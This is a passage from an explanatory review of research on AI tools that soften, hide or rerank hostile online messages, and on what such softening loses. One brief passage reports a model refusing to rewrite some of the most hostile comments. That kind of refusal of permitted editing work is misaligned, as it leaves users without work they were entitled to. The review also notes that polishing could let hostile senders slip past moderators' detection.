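AI can also mediate without rewording anyone's messages. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in 2024, takes the opinions of a small group and writes a statement that its members might share. Huq and colleagues report that it increased agreement and reduced division within groups, while people who only saw one another's opinions did not converge in the same way. This approach avoids insults because participants respond to a common text instead of each other. It is better suited to a citizens' assembly that has to produce a recommendation than to a comment thread, where nobody has to agree and a shared statement could hide a conflict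 that Mouffe would want in the open.

### Softening what people read

All of these tools help writers. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, instead tested whether American conservatives become more receptive as readers when software softens a finished text. They used ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel, that other conservatives had rated as especially untrustworthy. OpenAI's o3-mini model replaced the emotive words with milder ones. For example, it changed "attack" to "criticism" in a headline about Donald Trump and the Civil Rights Act.

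Softer wording did not lead 176 conservative readers to find the headlines less biased, more trustworthy or more complete, nor did it make them more open to considering the writer's perspective. A separate group that saw both versions side by side rated the softened ones as slightly less biased, so readers could detect the change when they could compare the two. A reader who sees only the softened text, as Tom would with a rewriting tool in his browser, cannot make that comparison.

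In a further experiment, with 176 conservatives and 172 liberals, the model could also rephrase whole sentences to suit a conservative style. The Civil Rights Act headline now said that critics saw the policy as permitting discrimination, rather than stating that it did. This time conservatives found the headlines less biased and more trustworthy, and readers overall were more willing to consider the perspective. Liberals did not react against the changes and also trusted the reframed headlines slightly more.

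Feroz and Kunst also asked language models to rate the same headlines while playing each participant, with the same age, politics and other traits. Companies could test a new filter this way before releasing it, because simulated readers are cheap and quick. The table shows how much each kind of rewriting changed the ratings of conservative readers and of the conservatives o3-mini simulated.

| Rewriting | Measure | Human readers | Simulated readers |
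|---|---|---|---|
| Milder words | Trust (1 to 7) | +0.05 | +0.27 |
| Milder words | Perceived bias (0 to 6) | −0.09 | −0.44 |
| New framing | Trust (1 to 7) | +0.37 | +0.54 |
| New framing | Perceived bias (0 to 6) | −0.34 | −0.96 |

In both human results, the effect of milder words was indistinguishable from zero. Simulated readers responded strongly to the same changes, whichever of the six models played them. In the test of the new framing, three of the six models also wrongly predicted that liberals would dislike it. A developer who relied on simulated readers would have concluded that replacing the harsh words worked.

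Reframing the headlines did help, but it came closer to changing their message. Conservative raters thought a factual claim had changed in 38% of their comparisons for reframed headlines, against 24% for headlines with milder words. The reframed headline's stance is also weaker, because a reader can accept that critics hold a view without agreeing with them. The experiment used headlines by professional journalists rather than insults from strangers, and deleting "clowns" might help more than softening "attack". But it does suggest that readers react to a hostile text's substance as well as its vocabulary.

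### Whether people trust a softened message

People who feel understood by a conversation partner may feel differently if they learn that software wrote the partner's words. Early evidence comes from "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that messaging apps offer. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes research on them, including 2023 experiments by Hohenstein and colleagues. The suggested replies were more positive than people's own would have been, and people who actually used them came across better. But people who believed their partner was using them judged the partner less cooperative and more domineering.

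Writers therefore benefited from using AI suggestions, but were penalised when readers believed they had used them. *Are you an AI?*, a 2026 study of crisis counselling, notes that people struggle to distinguish AI-written text from human text and rate messages lower when they suspect AI, whether or not they are right. It also cites evidence that reviewers who did not know the source found AI-assisted messages more human and empathetic than those counsellors wrote alone. An unusually polite writer who used no AI could lose trust for the same reason as someone who accepted a suggestion.

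Suspicion probably grows as the tools spread. In Møller and colleagues' study, participants in groups without AI tools thought that about one in seven of the others used AI, compared with around four in ten in groups that had the tools. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a related "Replicant Effect", in which people lose trust when they believe the text around them is a mixture of AI and human writing. A platform with an optional tone filter would create this mixture.

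Rashed and Jahanbakhsh's badges show that readers can value disclosure when they choose the filter themselves, but disclosure does not restore trust in a writer. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people trusted individuals and organisations less after learning of their AI use, mainly because they considered it less legitimate. Trust fell even among people who already suspected AI use, though it fell less among those with a positive view of AI.

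Warm messages seem especially likely to lose their effect when readers know that AI helped write them. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people saw the sender of a message labelled as AI-assisted as less warm, and thought the message revealed less about the sender's moral character. The proposed explanation is that readers take the effort of writing as evidence of feeling. Apologising in one's own words takes effort, but anyone can accept a suggested apology with one click. If everyone uses such tools, people may have to write ever warmer messages to make the same impression.

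This is a problem for the approach that worked in the gun-policy chats. Restatement and validation helped because they suggested that the writer had listened, and a reader who learned about the assistant would doubt that. Removing an insult may be safer. If the shopkeeper deletes "clowns" on a tool's advice, Tom can still check the claim about the ten o'clock van, even if he doubts the shopkeeper's sincerity. But a sentence the tool adds, such as "I can see how much you care about the fumes", is worth little to Tom unless the shopkeeper means it.

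How the writer responds to doubts may also matter. In the crisis-counselling study, counsellors who acknowledged a client's suspicion and reassured them had much better outcomes than those who avoided the subject. Strangers arguing about a street have less reason to be patient than a counsellor does, but they could still answer honestly when someone asks.

Not every study finds a penalty for suspected AI use. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* found none. The experiments that do find one mostly compare messages that differ only in whether people think AI was involved. In a hostile thread, however, the person who receives a softened comment would otherwise have received an insult, and may prefer a polite message even if its sincerity is doubtful.

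## Does seeing less hostility change behaviour or attitudes?

Most experiments on conversations between strangers gave AI help to the people writing. Platforms more often change what readers see, by hiding hostile posts or ranking them lower, and they rarely tell anyone. Tests of this on real feeds, lasting weeks or months, have produced results that seem to conflict. Nextdoor members behaved the same with a filter as without one. Facebook and Twitter users read less, and their own posts became less toxic. Americans with reordered feeds disliked the other party slightly less, but in another experiment people with filtered feeds became more anxious and depressed.

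### Hiding offensive posts on Nextdoor

Grüning and Katsaros ran two trials on Nextdoor, where members join under their real names and home addresses and talk only to people who live nearby. In each trial, they gave a filter to a random half of 100,000 members.

The 2022 trial tested a filter that hid a comment only after a member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a Nextdoor model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. Many people had read such comments by then, so the filter cut views of offensive comments by only 12%. Members with the filter visited, read and wrote roughly as much as those without it.

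A weak filter could explain that result, so the researchers tested a stronger one in a trial that began in November 2023. Perspective scored posts and comments almost as soon as they appeared, and the filter removed anything that scored 0.70 or more from the newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95% and views of offensive comments by about 70%. Over the next 60 days, members with the filter visited, read and wrote as much as members without it, and wrote as many offensive posts and comments.

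The paper's abstract reports no significant effect on any of the 13 other measures in this trial, but the results contain one exception. The average toxicity score of the comments that members viewed fell by 4.8% with the filter and 2.6% without it (*p* = 0.005). This is weak evidence of a change in behaviour, because removing the highest-scoring comments lowers the average of the rest even if members act as they did before.

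The Nextdoor filter also had very little to hide. Among members without it, about 1 in 1,700 post views and 1 in 400 comment views were of offensive content. Grüning and Katsaros found that, of 40,000 participants, 93% had seen nothing offensive in the month before the trial, and more than two thirds had not visited the site at all. The filter could hardly change the behaviour of people who had seen nothing offensive. The 2,828 participants who had seen something offensive did not change either, but a group that small can reveal only larger effects.

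Grüning and Katsaros also see these results as good news for platforms. Companies often fear that hiding content will drive users away, but it did not do so on Nextdoor.

### Whether the author finds out

Nextdoor did not tell authors that it had hidden their posts. Grüning and Katsaros think this helps explain why people kept writing offensive posts, and they cite a 2023 study of Facebook by Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West. Facebook's software scored comments for how likely they were to break its rules, then hid some and deleted others. When Facebook deleted a comment, it notified the author, who became less likely to post similar comments. When it only hid a comment, the researchers found no effect on either of their measures.

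This fits the Twitter prompt experiment, in which authors knew that software had objected to their words and later wrote fewer offensive tweets.

The Nextdoor trials cannot test this explanation because they compared members who read through a filter with members who did not, and the filter treated posts by both groups alike. They show that readers who see less hostility don't write less of it, but not how authors react when a platform hides their own posts. The Facebook study did examine authors, but deletion differs from hiding in more than the notice, since it also removes the comment for everyone and may make the author fear a worse penalty next time.

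Researchers could test this directly by hiding comments and notifying only some of the people who wrote them. Grüning and Katsaros expect that such a notice would reduce offensive posting. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to tell authors when they remove or demote a post. If a platform pushed the shopkeeper's "clowns" comment down the thread and said so, the shopkeeper could rewrite it, rather than seeing only that nobody had answered.

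### Hiding toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid far more than Nextdoor did, and without a platform's help. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a desktop browser extension. For two weeks it only recorded what people saw and did. For the next six weeks, without notice, it hid from a random group all text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored above 0.3 for toxicity.

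The extension hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies in these users' browsers, which lowered the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%. An engagement index that combined measures such as time spent, posts read, reactions and advertisements seen fell by 0.054 standard deviations. On Facebook, users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (a 9% drop) and saw 27% fewer advertisements.

Users with the filter spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the filter hid nothing. If only one platform filters hostile speech, its users may therefore shift some of their time to sites that don't.

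The average toxicity of users' own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never altered anything they wrote. This is the best field evidence for the theory that reading hostile posts makes people write more hostile ones. Users may have copied the calmer tone around them, or they may just have had fewer insults to answer. If the second explanation is right, the toxicity of their writing would return to its earlier level as soon as they switched the filter off.

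To find out why people read toxic posts, the researchers then ran a survey experiment in which they showed posts to 4,120 people and let them open the comments. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though it earned them no extra money. The researchers also asked how much people would have to be paid to read similar posts again. They found suggestive evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, but people did not want more to read a profane one. People found the profane post more entertaining than a similar clean one, and the hateful post less entertaining.

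Engagement is therefore a poor guide to whether a filter makes its users better off, because people may click on an argument they would rather not have seen. The results also suggest that readers care about the difference between rudeness and hatred, which a single toxicity score does not capture.

### Ranking hostile posts lower

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report a six-month experiment that began during the 2024 American election campaign and ended in February 2025. The 9,386 people analysed had installed a browser extension that could reorder, add or remove posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. Each person kept the platforms' own ranking or received one of five alternatives.

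Only one of the five methods ranked hostile posts lower. It used Perspective to score each post for six qualities, including reasoning, respect and curiosity, and subtracted points for features such as insults, threats, stereotyping and moral outrage. It deleted no posts, and a typical post moved by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50.

The table shows each method's effect in standard deviations. The polarization index combines how warmly people felt towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends in it. The experience index combines answers to four questions, including whether people had learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly. A lower score means worse experiences. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

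| Ranking method | Affective polarization | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts higher, hostile posts lower | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Constructive posts higher | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Political posts replaced with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Political posts replaced with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| News from reliable outlets added | −0.044* | −0.068* |
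| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* |

Taken together, the five methods reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, from an average of about 40. This result is less certain than the one for the index, as it is significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues compare it with a rise in American affective polarization of about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that rise. Other attempts to reduce polarization have an average effect of 5.4 degrees, but most are single encounters whose effects may soon wear off, whereas a platform could keep a ranking method running indefinitely.

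The method that ranked hostile posts lower did better than the average of the five methods. It also raised general trust in other people by about 0.1 standard deviations. The version without the penalty for hostility had a smaller effect, indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the penalty. But the two versions did not differ significantly, and adding news reduced polarization just as much without ranking anything lower. The experiment is modest evidence that less hostility reduces polarization, and weaker evidence that removing hostility is the best way to reduce it.

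The penalty covered moral outrage as well as rudeness. Perspective's moral outrage category includes anger at people who seem to violate the commenter's ethical standards, so the shopkeeper's "I am furious that nobody asked the shops" might be penalised. The category had a small weight, but it covered the kind of anger that Lorde and Srinivasan defend.

People in the experiment reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of the two methods that added news or stereotype-defying posts from sources they had not chosen to follow. Ranking hostile posts lower had no significant effect on people's experience, support for political violence, empathy with the other party, well-being or knowledge of the news.

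People whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower spent about half a minute more a day on X and slightly less on Facebook and Reddit, with no significant change in the total. Engagement did fall when the extension hid toxic posts outright. The difference may be because reordering leaves every post in the feed for people who scroll far enough.

Stray and colleagues compare their results with a shorter experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025. Piccardi's team used a browser extension to rank posts expressing partisan hostility lower on X, and after ten days the gap in warmth had narrowed by 2.1 degrees. The similar size of the two results makes both more believable. Researchers working with Meta found no effect on polarization when they restored chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, but none of those changes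 singled out hostile posts.

Only 3,739 people completed the last survey in Stray's experiment, though participants dropped out at similar rates in every group. The extension could not change what people saw on their phones, so the effect of reordering a whole feed may be larger.

### Anxiety and depression

Some of the same researchers used the extension to study mental health in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026). They expected that hiding toxic posts could improve or worsen users' mental health, and found that hiding them made it worse.

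The filter ran on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. It hid every post and comment that Perspective scored above 0.33, and for half of its users it also hid posts that portrayed opponents as inferior or as not belonging. The posts below moved up to fill the gap, although hidden Facebook comments left the words "Deleted comment". In the comparison group, the extension hid nothing for some people and a similar number of posts at random for others. Toxic posts and comments made up 7.75% of what the comparison group saw and 0.05% of what people with the filter saw.

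Participants answered two questionnaires that doctors use to screen for anxiety and depression. After six weeks, symptoms had risen by 0.15 standard deviations more among people with the filter than in the comparison group (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.25). That is 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1.0 point on a 27-point depression scale. The filter raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either condition, which was 31% at the start, by 12 percentage points.

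Several features of the experiment make this hard to dismiss:

- Hiding random posts did not worsen symptoms, so the cause was not just a thinner or disrupted feed.
- The effect was similar in the 2024 campaign and in a second round in 2025, outside any campaign.
- Symptoms were still higher after 12 weeks, though that estimate is less precise.
- The researchers had registered symptoms as their main outcome in advance, and their registered analysis gives a similar answer.

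The sample is the main weakness. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues planned to recruit about 2,578 people but enrolled 1,394, and only 664 entered the main analysis. Equal shares dropped out with and without the filter, which limits the bias, but the estimate is still less precise than planned. The effect is also surprisingly large. In an earlier experiment, people who gave up Facebook for four weeks gained only 0.09 standard deviations in well-being.

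The result also fits poorly with the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where ranking hostile posts lower changed well-being by 0.003 standard deviations. The margin of error was about 0.05, which rules out a loss as large as 0.15. Stray's team asked about cheerfulness, rest and interest in life rather than symptoms, and their method only moved hostile posts down the feed. These differences may explain the gap, but the result needs a larger replication before anyone treats it as settled.

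Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that symptoms worsened because people felt more alone. A hostile post shows that others care about the same dispute, and a reader who no longer sees such posts may feel alone with an opinion. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. But the researchers added the loneliness questions only after the first round had shown worse symptoms, and the main estimate comes from the second round alone. They also mistakenly left out one of the three standard questions. The evidence for this explanation is therefore weaker than the evidence that symptoms rose.

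Differences between users also fit the explanation. The effect was larger for people who saw more posts from ordinary personal accounts than from public figures and organisations. It was substantial for people who mainly used Facebook or X, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where discussions are organised more around topics than personal ties. It was also larger for Democrats and Republicans than for independents. These are associations, because researchers can't randomly assign people to a party or a circle of friends.

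The researchers also used a language model to sort the toxic political posts by which party they favoured, counting an attack on one party as favouring the other. On X, 44% of these posts favoured the reader's own party, 15% favoured the other and the rest were unclear. A filter would therefore hide allies' abuse of the other side more often than abuse of the reader's side. Tom might lose ten posts in which other supporters call the shopkeepers dinosaurs for every three in which a shopkeeper calls him a clown. But most of the toxic posts were not about politics. Only about 9% were political on Facebook, and between 25% and 34% on X, depending on the reader's party.

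Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues do not want platforms to stop moderating. They measured only the people who read filtered feeds, not the targets of abuse, who may gain a great deal. They propose that platforms cover toxic posts with a warning that readers can click through, or let readers set their own cut-off for toxicity. Their proposal resembles the case for letting readers control their filters, but it is based on concern for readers' health rather than their freedom.

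### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments that changed what readers saw. The fraction of content removed is the share of posts and comments that the filter hid.

| Experiment | Content removed | What readers wrote | Other main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grüning and Katsaros, 2022 | Under 0.1% of comments | No change | No change in use |
| Grüning and Katsaros, 2023 | About 0.1% | No change | No change in use |
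| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, on engagement | 7% | 25–30% less toxic | Less time on Facebook |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, on mental health | About 8% | Not studied | More symptoms of anxiety and depression |
| Stray and colleagues, hostile posts lower | None, only reordered | Not yet reported | Slightly less polarization |

The experiments probably disagree mainly because they hid different amounts of content. The 73% reduction on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube came from hiding about 70 times as large a share of what people saw as the 95% reduction on Nextdoor. If the effect on engagement grew in proportion to the amount hidden, the drop of 0.054 standard deviations on the first three sites would shrink to less than 0.001 on Nextdoor. The Nextdoor trials could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.02, so their null result does not contradict the other experiments.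 It shows that hiding the worst posts on a fairly civil site changes little, but the effect might be different on a site full of abuse.

The cut-offs also differed widely. Nextdoor hid posts with a Perspective score of 0.70 or more, while the mental health experiment hid those above 0.33. The conversion formula for Perspective scores gives a comment at 0.33 about a 4% chance of being toxic on a site like Civil Comments, compared with 16% at 0.70. The lower cut-off therefore probably hid many mild remarks, such as a friend swearing about the weather, and people may have minded losing those more than losing abuse.

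The experiments also measured the hostility of users' writing differently. Nextdoor counted offensive posts and comments, which members wrote so rarely that even a large fall would have been hard to detect. The engagement experiment averaged the toxicity of everything users wrote, so it could detect many small changes in tone.

Lower polarization and greater loneliness may have a common cause. In Stray's experiment, people felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, though neither change was statistically significant by itself. Someone who sees less of their own side's anger might feel less loyal to it and more alone. Nobody has tested this, but a separate paper on political attitudes in the mental health experiment could help because it draws on the same participants.

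All of these experiments filtered the feeds of scattered individuals. People whose posts were filtered had no reason to write differently, because nearly all their other readers still saw the posts. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform reordered everyone's feed, because politicians, journalists and others who compete for attention would write posts that rank well. They might give more reasons and fewer insults, or switch to insults that a classifier does not recognise.

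### The quality of argument

None of these experiments measured whether people argued better, and a less toxic post may still contain no argument. The researchers counted posts, minutes spent and toxic words, and asked about feelings towards parties, trust and health. They did not check whether people gave more reasons, answered their opponents' points or learned what their opponents wanted.

Grüning and Katsaros acknowledge that most of their measures capture the volume of interaction, not its quality. They considered using Perspective's newer scores for constructive qualities, but these were available for too little of the trial. Stray's team came closest to measuring quality, with questions about news and empathy, and found no significant change in either. Knowing whether a headline is true is also very different from understanding another person's reasons, such as why a shopkeeper needs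 deliveries at ten.

A filter could improve the tone of a debate but make the arguments worse if it hides objections that nobody else raises. Readers might also see more arguments if insults had been driving thoughtful people away. The before-and-after study of the *New York Times* found almost no change in the quality of comments.

Researchers already have much of the data for a better test. Stray's team recorded 196 million posts and comments that participants saw and 1.2 million that they wrote, across all five ranking methods and the comparison group. Human raters or a language model could score a sample of replies for whether each one gives a reason and whether it addresses what the other person said.

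## What is lost when a message is softened?

When a filter hides a rude comment, readers also lose whatever the comment was about. Rewording the comment keeps the subject but may lose other things, such as how angry or contemptuous the writer was. Researchers have measured both losses on real posts, mostly with software instead of human readers.

### Subjects that disappear with hostile posts

Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, studied how deleting toxic posts would change American political talk on a platform. They took 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of US accounts, scored each for toxicity with Perspective, deleted those above a cut-off and compared the remaining tweets with the full set.

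To make that comparison, they used BERTweet, a language model that turns each tweet into 768 numbers. The numbers serve as coordinates, so tweets with similar meanings lie close together. In their example, "The CEO resigned yesterday" lies near a sentence about a chief executive stepping down and far from one about a possum stealing a hamburger. Deleting tweets at random thins the whole cloud of points evenly, while deleting them mostly from certain regions changes its shape.

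The researchers measured the change with the Bhattacharyya distance, which is larger the less two clouds overlap. If *p*(*x*) is the density of tweets at point *x* before the deletion and *q*(*x*) the density afterwards, the distance is

*D* = −ln ∫ √(*p*(*x*) *q*(*x*)) d*x*

For two identical clouds the integral is 1 and the distance is 0.

A toxicity cut-off of 0.80 removed 3% of the tweets. This distorted the cloud of tweets about as much as randomly deleting 4 of the 67 topics a separate program had sorted them into, which held about 6% of the tweets. Deleting 3% of the tweets at random had no effect. Insults aimed at politicians lost the largest share of their tweets, and racism, Donald Trump and the Black Lives Matter movement were also among the topics that lost the most. The pattern held with other toxicity classifiers and in German and Italian samples.

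Of the distance, 96% came from a narrower spread of tweets and 4% from a shift in their centre. Deletion therefore mainly removed the edges of the debate and did less to push it in one direction. Habibi and colleagues regard this as a loss, because posts at the edges express positions that few people voice.

However, the comparison with 4 topics depends on a simplification. The researchers calculated the distance as if both clouds had the bell shape of a normal distribution, and got about 0.07 for the 0.80 cut-off. Under the exact formula above, deleting 3% of the tweets cannot produce a distance of more than about 0.015, whichever tweets are deleted. A few unusual tweets can change the simplified result a lot, and abusive tweets are often unusual. The study is good evidence that toxic posts are not spread evenly across subjects, but "4 of 67 topics" is a rough guide to the size of the loss.

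It also measures only the immediate effect. If deleting abuse encouraged quieter people to post, they might bring some of the lost subjects back.

### Whether anything is worth saving

To test whether deletion removes only abuse that nobody would miss, Habibi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the tweets that scored above 0.50 for toxicity. They told the model to make the tweets less toxic with as few changes as possible and to preserve their content, style and tone. The average toxicity score fell from 0.71 to 0.26.

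Replacing toxic tweets with rewritten versions distorted the cloud less than deleting them did. If the tweets had contained nothing but abuse, deletion and rewriting should have done equal damage. The advantage of rewriting was small for the most toxic tweets, many of which are pure insult, and grew as the toxicity cut-off was lowered to include tweets with more content besides insults. It was also smaller for topics where much of the usual vocabulary is abusive.

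In a second test, the researchers adjusted the coordinates to remove the directions that separated toxic tweets from their rewritten versions. Deleting toxic tweets still distorted the cloud, though somewhat less. Both tests suggest that deleting hostile posts removes subject matter that rewriting can partly preserve, like the ten o'clock van in the shopkeeper's comment about Mill Street.

### One tweet before and after

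One tweet in the study addresses the more than 60 million "so-called Americans" who voted for what the writer calls racist, hateful rubbish, using a coarser word than "rubbish." It ends with a two-word obscenity in capitals, and Perspective scored the tweet 0.96. GPT-4o-mini kept most of the tweet but changed the coarse word to "nonsense" and the obscenity to "I strongly disagree with you."

A reader of the softened version can't tell that the writer has given up on talking with these voters. People who say they disagree usually have a position to defend and may listen to an answer, so a voter might reply with reasons and get abuse back. The reader also can't tell how much contempt the writer feels, because someone only mildly annoyed might also say "I strongly disagree."

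Yet the rewrite kept "so-called Americans", which suggests that people who voted the wrong way do not truly belong to the country. The model removed the incivility but left a phrase that comes close to intolerance. It did the same with a tweet, scored 0.57, that proposed putting gay people, Black people, Mexicans and others on an island together. The new version names the groups more respectfully but makes the same proposal.

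Another rewrite hid the intolerance instead. A tweet to the Auschwitz museum sarcastically thanked it for its hospitality to Jews, then directed an obscenity at them. In the rewrite, the writer has "strong feelings about this topic." A Jewish reader or a moderator would want to know what those feelings were. Habibi and colleagues accept that some posts cannot be salvaged and that rewriting does not suit threats or defamation.

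The score used to compare the rewritten tweets with their originals barely reflects such losses. On a scale where 1 is the closest possible match in meaning, the rewrites averaged 0.97. But pairs of tweets from the sample average roughly 0.7, so even unrelated tweets score fairly high. A high score shows that a rewrite is still about the same subject, but not that a reader would learn the same things about the tweet's author.

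### How hostile the writer was

Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, tested what a reader can still infer about the writer after a language model polishes a message. They collected 33,841 English messages, some already labeled for toxicity, politeness, irony, empathy, distress or strength of emotion, and the rest for topic or positive or negative sentiment. They then asked four small, freely downloadable models to polish each message before sending and keep its meaning.

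The researchers used classifiers in place of readers. For toxicity, they trained one on the original comments to estimate the human ratings, then tested it on new comments before and after polishing. They measured how closely its ranking of the comments by toxicity matched the human ranking, with 1 being a perfect match. The classifier scored 0.83 on the originals and 0.345 on the versions polished by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. By this measure, polishing left 42% of the toxicity signal.

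Across 14 combinations of model and instruction, for each tenth of its wording that changed, a message lost 9.7 percentage points of its toxicity signal, 7.8 points of its politeness signal and 2.5 points of its signal for strength of emotion. The loss was under one point for irony, empathy, sentiment and topic. A model can therefore keep a message's topic, and even its irony, while erasing much of the evidence of how hostile it was.

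The loss was greatest among the most toxic comments. The classifier rated the most toxic fifth 1.88 standard deviations lower after Llama had polished them, and the least toxic fifth only 0.16 lower. Chen and Chen compare this with an audio compressor, which turns down the loudest sounds until they are close to the rest. In one example, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". Before polishing, the classifier scored this comment 0.33 and another 0.93, in the same order as the human ratings. Afterwards they scored 0.04 and 0.01, so the more hostile comment looked like the milder one.

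Polishing also made messages seem warmer. The classifiers scored the polished texts higher for empathy and distress, especially where the originals had shown little, so a reader could think that an indifferent stranger cared.

Strength of emotion survived much better, with 93% of the signal left after Llama polished the text. That may partly reassure anyone who agrees with Lorde and Srinivasan that listeners should hear justified anger. But this result comes from emotional tweets, not the hostile comments, so it doesn't show that a softened insult still conveys its writer's anger.

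### Whether readers can learn to correct for it

Readers could learn to mentally add the hostility back if AI softened every message by the same amount, but not if it turned a mild message and a vicious one into nearly the same text.

To separate these possibilities, Chen and Chen retrained the toxicity classifier on polished comments. It had scored 0.830 on the originals and 0.345 on the polished versions. Retraining raised the second score to 0.533, recovering 39% of the loss. For politeness, retraining recovered 54%. They also told a language model that an AI had polished the comments and asked it to judge what the original writers had felt, but this recovered only 6% of that model's loss on toxicity.

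Some filters mark altered posts, as DIY-MOD does with a badge. Given the last result, knowing that a post was reworded probably won't help readers judge how hostile its author was, so DIY-MOD's link to the original matters more than the badge.

The models destroyed the signal by making the edits people usually want from a writing assistant. Llama removed repeated punctuation from 84% of the messages that contained it, profanity from 82% and exclamation marks from 71%, but first-person pronouns from only 5%. Profanity and heavy punctuation can come from contempt or from careless writing, and a model looking at a single message can't easily tell which it is removing.

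Chen and Chen simulated a platform that ranks senders by hostility, for example to decide which messages a moderator should check first. They let a random half of the senders polish their messages with Llama. Among the most hostile tenth of senders, the ranking identified 73% of those who had not polished their messages and 6% of those who had.

Tone filters are partly meant to hide hostility, so a reader who wants fewer insults will not complain that a classifier can't find them. But moderators also look for people who may go on to harass others, and the targets of a hostile writer may want to know whom to avoid. If tools that soften messages before they are posted become common, the most hostile writers could use them to reach their targets without being noticed. The simulation chose at random which writers used such a tool, so it doesn't show how many hostile writers would choose to.

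Llama also declined to rewrite 7.5% of the comments in the toxicity set, almost all of them among the most hostile. The three other models declined 0.1% or fewer. Chen and Chen conclude that refusal silences the most extreme senders, but that is true only if comments can't reach anyone without passing through the tool. With an author-side tool, the sender can still post the original, so the milder comments get softened and the worst go out unchanged. With a reader-side tool, the developer has to decide what to show in place of a comment the model won't rewrite, and the tool may end up deleting the comment.

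### Light editing

The model and the instruction strongly affected how much signal survived. The table shows the results for Llama and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B.

| Model | Instruction | Wording changed | Toxicity signal left | Politeness signal left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Polish | 36% | 42% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Polish but keep the exact tone | 37% | 64% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sound more professional | 63% | 28% | 42% |
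| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct the grammar only | 6% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | Polish | 10% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | Polish but keep the exact tone | 2% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | Sound more professional | 29% | 60% | 81% |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct the grammar only | 3% | 100% | 99% |

Qwen3-14B kept almost all of the toxicity signal when asked only to polish the messages. Translating the messages into German and back changed 21% of the wording but preserved 92% of the signal. The loss comes more from the style a model rewrites toward than from the number of words it changes.

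A tone filter that edited as lightly as Qwen3-14B, though, would still show users most of the insults they installed it to avoid. Qwen3-14B preserved the evidence of hostility because it left most of the hostility in place. It removed profanity from only 26% of the messages that contained it, and the classifiers' average ratings hardly changed.

A better filter would make every message less hostile, but a furious comment would still read as angrier than an irritated one. It might turn the shopkeeper's "clowns" into "I am furious that nobody asked the shops", and a milder complaint into "I wish someone had asked the shops". Chen and Chen suggest training models to preserve such differences. None of their instructions asked a model to remove hostility, so the study doesn't show how well a model would remove it if told to. They also didn't test the larger commercial models that many people use,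 or human readers, who can look at a writer's other posts.

Another study suggests that even light editing by AI can weaken the emotion in a conversation. *When AI Polishes Our Words, Does It Polish Away Our Feelings?* (Maddox, 2026) describes work at Warwick Business School in which a language model paraphrased 50,000 tweets about climate change. Strongly negative and strongly positive tweets both became milder, even when the researchers told the model to preserve the sentiment or focus on correcting grammar. When the researchers used the paraphrases to repeat an earlier analysis of how the Covid-19 pandemic had affected the mood of climate tweets, several relationships kept their direction but changed in strength.

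This can be compatible with Chen and Chen's finding that nearly all the information about sentiment survived, because they tested only whether a classifier could still tell positive, negative and neutral messages apart. A tweet that goes from enraged to displeased is still negative, so it would pass that test but count as softened in the Warwick study. Someone trying to judge how strongly the town objects to the Mill Street closure needs to see that difference in intensity.

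Models also dampen negative emotion in text they write themselves. Xu, Zhu and colleagues had four models continue and answer climate discussions from Twitter and Reddit, and their text stayed on topic but was calmer than what people had written. AI-written replies may therefore make a thread calmer even when no one has asked for that.

### Training a model to keep the argument

These studies gave instructions to existing models. Other researchers have trained models specifically to clean up arguments. They had to define what counts as keeping the meaning, because training rewards a model for whatever meets that definition.

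Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, made the first attempt to rewrite inappropriate arguments automatically. Their idea of inappropriate is broader than rude. It covers excessive or deceptive emotion, a lack of seriousness or openness to other views, and text that is hard to follow. Nobody had a large collection of bad arguments paired with good rewrites from which a model could learn, so they used trial and error. A language model rewrote arguments from online discussions, and two programs scored each attempt:

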